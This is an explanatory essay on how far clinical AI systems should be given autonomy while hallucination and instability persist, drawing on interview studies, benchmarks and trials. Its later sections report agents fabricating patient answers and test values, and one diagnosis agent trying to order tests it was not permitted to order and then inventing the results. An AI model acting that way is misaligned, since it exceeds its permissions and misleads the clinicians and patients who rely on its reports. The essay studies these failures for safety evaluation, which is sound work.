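# Staging the autonomy of clinical AI while hallucination and instability remain unresolved

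## What do agency, hallucination and instability mean in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that helps care for patients, for example by reading scans, estimating risks, summarising records or answering questions about treatment. Much of the newer software uses large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Until recently these models mostly gave advice, and a clinician decided what to do with it. Developers are now connecting them to health records and prescribing software, so a model that writes about a drug can also order it. The models still sometimes produce false statements or leave out something important, and they can handle the same case differently on different occasions.

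### One renewal, five permissions

A patient with high blood pressure is running out of lisinopril, a common drug for the condition, and messages the clinic to ask for more. The patient's record lists a dose of 10 mg once a day. The clinic could let an AI system handle the message in any of five ways.

At the first and narrowest degree of permission, the system retrieves the record and shows a clinician the medication list and recent blood pressure readings. At the second, it also suggests an answer, such as a three-month renewal, which the clinician may take or ignore. At the third, it drafts the renewal, filling in the drug, dose and quantity on the prescription form. At the fourth, it can send the prescription to the pharmacy, but only after a clinician has approved it. At the fifth, it sends the prescription without a clinician's approval, which Utah is testing in pilots.

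Agency is the range of actions a system can take in pursuit of a goal. Autonomy is how far it may take those actions without a person approving each one. The steps from retrieving to sending after approval mainly increase agency, because each adds something the system can do. The step from sending after approval to sending alone adds no new action but removes the clinician's approval, so it increases autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats agency and autonomy as separately adjustable. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while an assistant with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Philosophers usually tie agency to acting intentionally, as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*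 (2026) notes, but whether software has intentions makes no difference to the renewal.

Now suppose the system gives the dose as 40 mg. If it may only retrieve, the error is a wrong line in a summary, with the medication list beside it. If it may draft, the error is a number in a dose box, which a hurried clinician could approve. If it may send prescriptions alone, the error becomes a bottle of 40 mg tablets. Because 40 mg is an ordinary dose of lisinopril for some other patients, a pharmacist has no obvious reason to query it, and the first person to notice may be the patient, dizzy from taking four times the usual amount. The error is the same in each case, but as the system gains autonomy, fewer people can catch it before it reaches the patient. The wrong dose may also end up in the medication list and be used for the next renewal. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the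 field, notes that a mistake at the start of the chain, in matching the patient or retrieving the data, can likewise propagate through every later step.

"Agentic", a word vendors like to use for systems with wide permissions, has no agreed meaning in healthcare. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI. Developers used the word to mean planning, memory and the use of tools. People closer to the clinic tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps, and one participant called the term "kind of a buzzword". Published definitions also differ. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four features: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools, memory that persists between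 steps, or several modules that share the work. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* requires more, including an explicit goal, planning and the ability to change course after checking intermediate results. A program that looks up a medication list and then writes a suggestion would be an agent under the survey's definition but probably not under the review's.

Here, a clinical agent means a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps in patient care, using tools such as the health record. The definition does not require any particular level of autonomy, so a system that needs approval for every prescription still counts as an agent.

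### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is plausible output that is false, or that neither the patient's record nor the medical evidence supports. The 40 mg is an example. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting such errors in clinical documents, gives a similar example, in which "aspirin 81 mg" becomes "aspirin 325 mg". These errors contradict an entry in the record, so a checker can find them by comparing the text with the record. An invented event, such as an appendectomy the patient never had, is harder to catch because no entry contradicts it. A checker can only notice that no entry supports it.

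Checking a draft against the record is also not enough. If the patient has become pregnant, a draft that renews lisinopril at 10 mg can match the medication list exactly and still be wrong, because the drug can harm a fetus. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) therefore counts an answer as free of hallucination only if its claims are both grounded in the patient's text and medically sound. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used a different definition. They studied notes that models wrote from transcripts of consultations, and they counted any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination, even if it was true. Because studies can define hallucination differently, their figures may not be comparable.

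An omission is clinically necessary information, or a necessary action, that the system leaves out. One person Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a missing milligram amount, which is "immediately dangerous". A prescription for "lisinopril, once daily" contains nothing false, but nobody can safely fill it because the dose is missing.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists omission as one type of hallucination. Separating omissions from hallucinations helps in practice, because finding them takes different work. The doctors who reviewed notes for Asgari and colleagues checked each sentence of the note against the transcript to find hallucinations, then each sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. They marked either kind of error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

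A system can omit a necessary action, just as it can omit words. Doctors periodically test kidney function and potassium in people who take lisinopril. If this patient's test is overdue and the system renews the drug without ordering the test, a log of the system's actions will contain a correct prescription and no sign of the omission.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it explains why the same model can produce different outputs from the same prompt and settings, as Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*.

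In a hypothetical example, a draft has reached the words "continue lisinopril", and the model gives "10" a probability of 80%, "20" a probability of 15% and "40" a probability of 5%. Most drafts will say 10 mg and about one in twenty will say 40 mg, and a sentence with the wrong dose will read just as well as one with the right dose.

Operators can make the software favor the more probable tokens by lowering a setting called the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales them to add up to one. In the example, "10" rises to about 96% and "40" drops to about 0.4%. Output often still varies between runs at a temperature of zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation largely to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so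 the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text that follows depends on that choice.

A temperature of zero does not make the text true, either. If "40" is the most probable token, the model will produce it nearly every time, even if it is wrong.

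Putting the chart into the prompt makes the right dose more probable, but nothing in this procedure checks the dose against the chart. A clear, specific note from a person is at least weak evidence that the writer looked something up. That inference fails for a language model, because the same process produces true and false sentences that are equally fluent. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* contrasts older risk models, which produce a wrong number when they fail, with language models, which can also produce a convincing explanation for it. Readers may then accept the error uncritically, particularly when they lack the expertise or time to verify it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*.

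### Three forms of instability

Instability is variation in a system's output or action when the case stays the same or changes only in ways that should not matter. It takes three forms.

The most obvious form of instability is variation between runs with identical inputs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave clinical agents the same task several times with every input fixed and compared the resulting orders. Some tasks led to an order on one run and none on the next, and in others the dose or the coded item changed. So the variation affects actions, not only phrasing. Two runs can also look different but amount to the same order, when only a timestamp has changed. Measuring instability therefore requires a rule for when two orders count as the same, and the result depends on that rule.

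A system is also unstable if rewording a request changes what it does. "Please refill my lisinopril" and "I'm nearly out of my blood pressure tablets" are the same request if the record lists only one such drug, so a system should not renew the prescription for the first message and book an appointment for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "robustness" for steadiness under changes like this and under changes in the system's surroundings, such as a date in another format or the fields of a record in another order. Shyr and colleagues report that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration uses "repeatability" for agreement under the same conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement under different conditions that the testers specify in advance.

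The third form appears after a model update. The vendor installs a newer version, and a request that went through last month now leads to a different dose or a refusal, even if nobody at the clinic changed anything. Tests from before the update describe a system the clinic no longer uses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that incident rates apply to a stated version of the measurement and are not properties of the model alone. In *Consistency over accuracy*, a study of language models on anatomy questions, Gürses and Ceylan recommend retesting periodically as the models evolve.

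Some variation is harmless. One good doctor might renew a drug for one month and another might renew it for three. Shyr and colleagues accept that clinicians can reasonably reach different conclusions, but in their view clinicians, unlike AI systems, can explain their conclusions.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Reliability is correct and consistent performance over repeated use in the intended setting. A system can have high accuracy and still be very unreliable.

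Two systems can each get 900 of 1,000 renewals right, for 90% accuracy, yet fail in different ways. One makes its 100 errors at random, so any patient could be affected. The other is wrong every time for patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of the clinic, and right for everyone else. Rabanser and colleagues object to accuracy scores because such scores cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

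With the random system, a patient who renews four times a year has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong renewal each year (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The other system gets every renewal right for patients with healthy kidneys and every renewal wrong for patients with kidney disease.

The two systems also need different remedies. If the clinic runs the system with random errors three times on each request and takes the majority answer, errors fall from 10% to about 3%, provided the three runs fail independently. Running the system that fails on kidney disease three times gives the same wrong answer each time. A rule that sends every patient with kidney disease to a clinician would remove all of that system's errors, but somebody first has to discover which patients the errors affect, and the average error rate hides this.

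A system can score perfectly on consistency and still fail some patients every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure one part of consistency by taking the share *p* of repeated runs that succeed on a task, computing (2*p* − 1)² and averaging the result over all tasks. The random system has *p* = 0.9 on every task and scores 0.64. The system that fails on kidney disease gets the wrong result for a tenth of its patients but scores 1, because its *p* is always either 1 or 0 and the formula gives 1 for both.

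*Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education*, which tested models several times on a surgical examination, uses "confident hallucination" for a model that repeated the same errors on every run and "stochastic instability" for one whose scores varied between passing and failing. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of models reading electrocardiograms, the most accurate model was the least consistent, and the most consistent model was the least accurate.

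Hallucination and instability are therefore separate faults that sometimes coincide. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* similarly divides hallucinations into arbitrary ones, which come and go under identical inputs, and systematic ones, which recur. A hallucinated 40 mg that appears in one draft out of twenty is also a case of instability, and a single test run will probably miss it. If the same error appears in every draft for this patient, it is stable, and one test would catch it as long as the test included a similar patient.

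## Why might greater agency have to wait for reliability?

Many people who work on healthcare AI would not give it more autonomy while it still invents facts and changes its answers. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, recorded this view in an interview study released in February 2026. They interviewed 20 people in the United States for 45 to 60 minutes each between August and December 2025. They analysed the transcripts, about 577 pages, with grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing an existing hypothesis. The team labelled passages by theme, using 67 labels in all, and looked for links between the labels, such as one between worries about trust and demands for oversight.

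As long as hallucination and instability remain unresolved, participants regard more agency as a serious risk and see no benefit in it. One participant, a professor of medicine and chief data scientist, described experiments with systems in which several AI agents work together. When asked which clinical trials a patient could join, the system sometimes listed four and "sometimes zero" for the same question about the same patient. A clinician who got zero would not know that another run had found four, and the patient might never hear about any of them.

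A research director in federal health IT wanted people to keep every decision. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who approves what the system proposes. This participant preferred "AI in the loop", where the system only monitors, summarises and flags issues for people to act on. In the lisinopril example, such a system could show the clinician the blood pressure readings and point out that a potassium test is overdue, but it would not change the prescription. The head of a healthcare AI startup said that clinicians "want determinism", meaning the same output every time from the same input. This participant thought that a system that is sometimes wrong reaches a limit, and had no idea what could raise it.

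Interviews like these can show how practitioners reason but not how often the systems fail, because nobody counted the failures. The account of the four trials is one person's recollection and doesn't include the number of runs. The sample also leans toward people with technical backgrounds at universities and companies, and the list of participants describes only two, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, as clinical end users. The interviews also ended before Utah's first prescribing pilot began. One participant knew of no system that would make a clinical judgment by itself, but Utah has since started testing some systems that do.

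### The argument in order

The participants did not set out their reasoning formally. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Medicine tolerates little error.
2. Hallucinations and unstable behavior are hard to see.
3. Autonomy removes the person who might have caught them.
4. When a task has several steps, an error in one step can spread to the later ones.
5. So a system's agency should not grow until these faults are resolved.

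In its strong version, the conclusion is that clinical AI systems should not be allowed to do more until developers have solved hallucination and instability. A weaker version limits any expansion to what the evidence supports for the task at hand. Both could rule out the same uses today. For example, under either version, a system that no one has tested on blood pressure prescription renewals should not send them. A careful trial with good results on those renewals would be enough under the weak version but not the strong one, because the same model might still invent an appendectomy in a discharge summary.

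The study's participants disagreed about how much agency AI should have. Some saw hallucination as a reason to give it none. Yet Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also describe a consensus on starting with low-stakes work, such as billing or requests for an insurer's approval, and moving to clinical tasks later. This staged approach is much closer to the weak version of the argument.

### Do the premises hold?

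How much error medicine can tolerate depends on whether mistakes can be corrected before they do harm. The professor who described the four trials said a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. Suppose two systems, one in a clinic and one in an emergency room, each make a serious mistake in 1 case out of 100. If follow-up in the clinic catches nine of every ten mistakes in time, 1 patient in 1,000 is harmed. If nobody in the emergency room catches them in time, 1 patient in 100 is harmed, so the emergency system would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to be equally safe.

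The setting is only a rough guide to whether an error can be reversed. An outpatient error can be reversed only if someone notices it, and a patient on a stable drug may not see a doctor for months. Lisinopril taken during pregnancy can also do harm that no later visit can undo. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors that persist longer in the clinical record, which would make some unnoticed outpatient errors count as more serious than they first appear. The premise therefore holds for medicine in general, but it doesn't set a single limit for every task.

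These errors are mostly hard to see for a clinician who reads one answer. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, a study of medical information written by language models, found that models can reach highly accurate decisions even when the source documents do not support a substantial share of the text. A reader who checks only whether the decision looks right will miss the unsupported statements. Users can also trust a particular product too much. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, participants trusted OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions, because it cites its sources and because they believed it does not hallucinate as ChatGPT does. Citations make an answer easier to check, but someone still has to read the sources.

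Errors are easier to find before a clinic installs a system, because testers can run it repeatedly and see whether its answers change. They don't need to know the right answer to see that if one run reports four trials and another reports zero, at least one is wrong. Finding an error that recurs in every run still requires comparing the output with the chart. How easily these errors go unnoticed therefore depends partly on how much work people put into looking for them.

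Autonomy, by definition, removes the person who approves each action. How much protection is lost depends on how many errors that person would have caught, and busy clinicians do not catch them all. Other people may still check the system's actions, such as a doctor who reviews a prescription a day later, but by then the patient may have taken the tablets.

Another problem is that this premise concerns autonomy, while the conclusion concerns agency. The loss of a reviewer is a reason not to let the system send prescriptions alone, but not a reason to stop it from drafting them for a clinician to approve.

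Errors can spread further in a system with more agency, because it can string more steps together. Five steps that each go right 98% of the time will all go right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), if failures are independent and no step corrects another. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, describes a 2025 experiment in which Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues at Stanford built a diagnostic system from the best-performing agent for each subtask. The agent that interpreted laboratory results was 85.5% accurate, but the whole system reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues add that agents which rarely hallucinated on their own did so at rates approaching 14% once connected, because early mistakes led later agents to fabricate.

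But another multi-agent system in the same experiment got 77.4% of diagnoses right with weaker agents, because they worked together better. Developers can test and improve this coordination. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing each part separately isn't enough, but weaker evidence that systems with many steps must wait.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if waiting does less harm than going ahead. A patient whose refill request sits unread for a week may go without the drug, and the clinician who eventually reads it can choose the wrong dose, as an AI can. Waiting could still be less harmful, and for emergency decisions it probably is. But showing this requires comparing the harms of both options, and a list of the ways AI fails leaves out the harms of waiting.

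### What would "resolved" mean?

If "resolved" means that a system never hallucinates and never varies, the strong version amounts to a permanent ban, because no finite test can establish that a system will never err. No clinician meets that standard either. Some people would accept a permanent ban for some tasks, but that is a different position from asking for patience. A doctoral student in the interview study, for example, doubted that anyone would ever want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine.

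A more modest meaning of reliability is that the system errs no more often than clinicians do on the same task. People can measure this, but they also need to account for how serious the errors are. A system that makes half as many mistakes as a doctor is still less safe if its mistakes are overdoses and the doctor's are missed refills.

"Resolved" could instead describe the whole arrangement around the model. The model still hallucinates sometimes, but software checks the dose against the record, and the system hands doubtful cases to a clinician. Judging this requires looking at how the system reached its result. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for testing clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as the final output. For example, a system that renews lisinopril without opening the kidney results has followed an unsafe process,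 even if the prescription is correct. Scores can also fail to distinguish a safe failure from a dangerous one. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an example from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in which a test of web-browsing agents gave zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. In a clinic, declining and calling a doctor is often the right thing to do.

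Each of these meanings except "never" has to refer to a particular task. Clinicians' error rates differ between renewing a drug and reading a scan, and a dose check that works for tablets cannot verify a diagnosis. Once defenders of the strong version say what they would accept as a solution, they are asking for evidence about specific tasks, which the weak version also requires.

The strong version also treats agency as a single quantity, although in practice a hospital grants permissions one at a time. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a viewpoint from July 2026, Dinc and Ardic would set separate limits for the patients and conditions a system covers, the actions it may take and the risk of the decision. In their example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may retrieve laboratory results and assess trends on its own, but must consult a clinician before it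 changes a dose or orders a scan. They would widen such limits gradually, through formal validation, as the agent proves reliable within narrow ones. Their cases illustrate how to divide permissions but don't show that patients do better as a result.

At least one product already works under a permission this narrow. ChestLink, which is certified for sale in Europe as a medical device, reports some normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. According to *Beyond autonomy*, it recognises 99.9% of abnormal X-rays as abnormal (its sensitivity) and reports 36.4% of normal ones alone, leaving the rest to a radiologist. Sorting images is a much simpler job than handling a patient's message, so we can learn little from ChestLink about hallucination in text. It does show that a system's full autonomy can be limited to one small decision.

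### Would a reliable system still belong in a supporting role?

Some people would keep a clinical model in a supporting role even if it never hallucinated and always treated the same case the same way, because their reasons for limiting it have little to do with those two faults.

The American College of Physicians, the largest medical specialty organisation in the United States, takes this view. In *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024), the College recommended limiting AI to "a supportive role in clinical decision-making". It wanted clear accountability and oversight, and physicians who could still decide for themselves if the software became unavailable. The College's *Quick Look*, a summary of that policy, describes its subject as predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk, so the College did not write the policy with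 prescribing agents in mind. But it kept the same stance in an August 2026 position paper on ethics. The College's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) asks for AI that augments clinical decisions and preserves physicians' judgment, and Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) lists preventing deskilling, the loss of skills through disuse, among the paper's concerns.

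Deskilling complicates the view that reliability is enough to justify greater autonomy, because it gets worse as the software improves. Doctors handle fewer cases themselves and are less prepared when the system goes down. How much this matters depends on the skill. Losing practice at diagnosing chest pain would be serious, while losing practice at approving routine refills might not be, though a doctor who stops handling refills also stops noticing which patients have missed their blood tests. The College's 2024 announcement does not distinguish between routine and difficult decisions, so someone who accepts its reasoning could still disagree with it about refills.

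*Beyond autonomy*, from a Northwestern University laboratory, argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" and should stop pursuing AI doctors, mainly because people supply empathy, judgment in unprecedented cases and accountability when decisions affect lives. It also points to the gap between tests and practice. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE beat primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, but in text conversations with no real patients. That gap has narrowed a little since. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol describes a small study with 100 adult patients in which AMIE matched primary care physicians at listing possible diagnoses and planning care.

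The commentary is less absolute than its title. It calls autonomy a spectrum and accepts it for low-risk, high-volume classification such as ChestLink's, but rules it out for high-stakes decisions about diagnosis and treatment. In effect, it holds the weak version with a fixed upper limit on autonomy. Some of its evidence also counts against teams of people and AI. It cites a 2024 study in which expert clinicians working with AI as teammates gave up correct judgments because the AI disagreed.

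Accountability is the hardest of these reasons to address with better software. Under current US malpractice law, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe it, physicians are responsible both when they follow harmful AI advice and when they ignore helpful advice. If no physician approves a prescription, it is less clear who is responsible for it. Reducing errors would make this question arise less often but would not settle it. Legislators could settle it, and some legal scholars have proposed tying liability to a system's degree of autonomy. Accountability is therefore a reason to wait for the law to change, which could happen well before hallucination disappears or long after.

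A third group of critics asks whether the tools help at all. In April 2026 *Nature Medicine* published an editorial, "Show us the evidence for the value of medical AI". The editors wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, that evidence of value to patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce", and that there is no clear agreement on how much evidence a claim of clinical impact needs. They saw premature adoption as a frequent result. According to Brady's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, they want developers to validate AI to the same standard as drugs, with evidence that matches the strength of the claim. A perfectly reliable system could still fail this test, for instance if it produced accurate summaries that nobody used.

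*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) supports the editors' view. Lunde looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 could be linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The evidence varies widely between technologies. Topol, a cardiologist and longtime writer on medical AI, counts 44 randomized trials of AI that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, with consistent benefits, but finds very little evidence that language models improve health outcomes. One of the few exceptions is a trial at a single eye center, where ophthalmologists who used AI made the right diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for those who did not. The doctors in that trial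 still made the decisions, so it supports using AI as an assistant but provides little evidence about AI acting alone.

Matching evidence to the claim is nearly the same as the weak version of the argument, and it would hold back most clinical agents for now because the evidence is so thin. In the meantime, people can gather the missing evidence. Topol wants large prospective trials, ideally randomized, before language models guide important diagnoses or treatments. For renewals, a clinic could start collecting evidence without giving the system any new permission. It could record the prescription the system would have sent, have a clinician write the real one without seeing the system's version, and compare the two.

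## How often do clinical AI systems invent or omit information?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study such summaries. The rates vary partly because some models are better than others and some summaries are harder to write. Researchers also count hallucinations differently, so two teams could examine the same notes and publish very different rates.

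### Sentences, notes and models

The 1.47% figure matches the one from Asgari and colleagues' study of consultation notes, in which doctors annotated 12,999 sentences that language models had written in 18 experimental configurations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the doctors marked 1.47% of the sentences, about 190, as hallucinations and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%. The two rates can't be added to get a total error rate, because the doctors checked the note's sentences for hallucinations and the transcript's sentences for omissions.

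Clinicians use whole notes, though, so the rate per note matters too. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 36% of notes contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36). About 18% contain one that could affect the patient's care. Real errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower both figures. Still, a researcher could defensibly report a rate of 1.5%, 18% or 36% for the same notes, depending on whether they count sentences with hallucinations, notes with hallucinations that could affect care, or notes with any hallucination.

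Some percentages count AI systems or physicians rather than outputs. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* summarises a comparison of eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems, in which 75% of the systems (six of the eight) overlooked contraindications, which are reasons why a patient should not take a drug. That figure doesn't measure how often patients would get an unsafe recommendation. The same review reports that 91.8% of physicians in another study had come across AI hallucinations.

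Hallucination rates depend on the task as much as on the denominator. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, general-purpose models read X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and 1,875 of their 2,520 assessments (74.4%) contained an invented finding. The share was 81.4% when the models saw only the image and 67.4% when they also received clinical context. In *The Convergence of Precision and Cognition in Biomedical AI*, Pinto-Coelho, Teixeira and Carmo (2026) repeat a rate of 8–15% for "current medical imaging systems" from an earlier review. They don't give the denominator, so readers can't tell from their editorial whether the two figures conflict.

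Testers can also raise the error rate by planting false information in the input. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, cites outside evidence that language models give detailed responses to made-up clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. That figure shows how models handle planted information, but it doesn't measure how often they make errors on ordinary charts.

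### Who judges, and how serious is the error?

Farrow and colleagues count omissions as hallucinations, and the taxonomy in *Large language models in healthcare* also includes those with clinical consequences, on the grounds that leaving out a contraindication may do as much harm as inventing a fact. A team using this taxonomy would report more hallucinations than Asgari and colleagues did for the same notes.

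Judging whether each sentence is wrong is also difficult. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, carefully defines hallucination and omission and gives several examples of each, but it reports no rate because the researchers found the errors too difficult to label reliably. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of language models instead and concluded that the jury could replicate physicians' judgment. Such a jury makes it practical to evaluate large samples, but its score measures whether a summary contains the facts it should, so it is better suited to finding omissions than inventions.

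Many studies do not measure how often these systems invent or omit information. Only 2 of the 11 studies in the Alzheimer's review quantified hallucinations or errors. One of the two found no invented answers to 60 questions from caregivers, but with so few questions the true rate could still be almost 5%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one study analysed the risk to patients.

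Studies that grade harm suggest that the type of error matters. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) reports 19 hallucinations by a system in a 290-bed Japanese hospital. The researchers graded errors as major or minor, as Asgari and colleagues had, and judged 10 of the hallucinations to be major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the twelve errors of context. The only omission was also major. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be wary of counting every error equally in a single rate.

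*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The models invented and omitted clinically relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average doesn't rule out rare, serious mistakes. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (2026) tested patient-friendly reports of heart scans and found one hallucination, a wrong inference that the patient had received a pacemaker. If that error reached the medical record, it could complicate a later decision about an MRI scan.

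### Agents that invent their own evidence

A clinical agent has to gather information before it reaches a conclusion, and it can invent that information instead. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenManus, an open-source agent system that they ran on Meta's Llama-4 model. The agent played the doctor in simulated consultations and had up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis, while other language models played the patient and supplied test results. The team used 214 cases from medical exam questions and 200 adapted from real hospital records.

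Reviewers compared the agent's reasoning and dialogue with each patient's record and counted two kinds of invention. The agent sometimes asked a question and assumed an answer the patient had never given, and sometimes invented test values without requesting them. More than 90% of cases contained at least one invention. A filter was then meant to remove inventions before they reached the conversation, and the team counted a case as affected if the agent still treated at least one invention as established fact.

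| Version of the agent | Inventions, exam cases | Exam cases affected after filtering | Inventions, hospital cases | Hospital cases affected after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 728 | 69.6% | 788 | 69.0% |
| With medical instructions | 512 | 43.5% | 520 | 30.0% |
| With medical instructions and more use of tools | 461 | 36.0% | 525 | 33.5% |

The paper's discussion gives the share of affected scenarios as approximately 30%, but that is the bottom of the range and applies only after filtering, to an agent with instructions and examples meant to limit hallucination. According to the abstract, safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations. This figure compares the 155 inventions that still got through in the most refined version with the 1,516 that the original version generated. In the original version, the filter itself blocked about 73%.

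Liu and colleagues labelled the inventions that got through as having "impacted on diagnosis", whether or not the diagnosis changed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between affected and unaffected cases. They suggest this may be because inventions prompted the agent to gather more information. Another possible reason is that the agents were often wrong anyway. The best versions correctly diagnosed 60.3% of the exam cases and 28.0% of the hospital cases, so there were few correct hospital diagnoses that an invention could have changed.

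### The Optimization Paradox

Connecting the best available agent for each step, as a hospital seeking a reliable system might do, backfired in the Stanford experiment that *Beyond autonomy* describes. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used records of real patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). A system had to choose tests, interpret the laboratory values and rank the possible diagnoses.

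The team first ran eight models on 1,190 cases, with each model doing all three jobs. They then picked the best model for each job: GPT-4o for gathering information, GPT-4.1 for interpreting laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis. They combined these into a "Best of Breed" system and tested it on another 1,190 cases, alongside 25 other combinations and the eight single models.

The combined system beat all eight single models at gathering and interpreting information. But it got only 67.7% of diagnoses right, which was worse than seven of the eight single models and 23 of the 25 other combinations. The top combination got 77.4% right. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash for gathering and interpretation and GPT-4o for diagnosis, the reverse of their roles in the combined system.

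The hallucination rate of nearly 14% comes from the same comparison. The "Best of Breed" system invented test results in 165 of the 1,190 cases (13.9%), while the top combination did so in 5 (0.4%). Both systems connected several agents, so the higher rate describes one badly matched system and is not a sound estimate for multi-agent systems in general, although Aránguiz Dias and colleagues presented it as what happens when agents are connected.

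Bedi and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the handover between agents. In 84 cases, the agent that gathered information stopped too early, often without the scans needed to diagnose pancreatitis. The diagnosis agent sometimes tried to order tests, which it had no permission to do, and then made up the results. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because almost twice as many cases had invented results as had too little information. The researchers also suspect that each model was used to a different way of presenting information, and that details got lost between them. Of the 174 cases that the top combination got right and the "Best of Breed" system got wrong, 81 involved made-up test results.

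Dividing the work among connected agents can also reduce errors, although it can increase them too. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) compared six models working alone on stroke treatment with the same models in a multi-agent framework. The framework lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

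### How often do the newest models guess?

Several of these clinical results come from models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama-4. They are useful for seeing how systems fail, but their rates are history. More current figures are available from a general test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions in six domains, one of which is health, from a firm that compares AI models. A model may decline to answer, and the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate like this:

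wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

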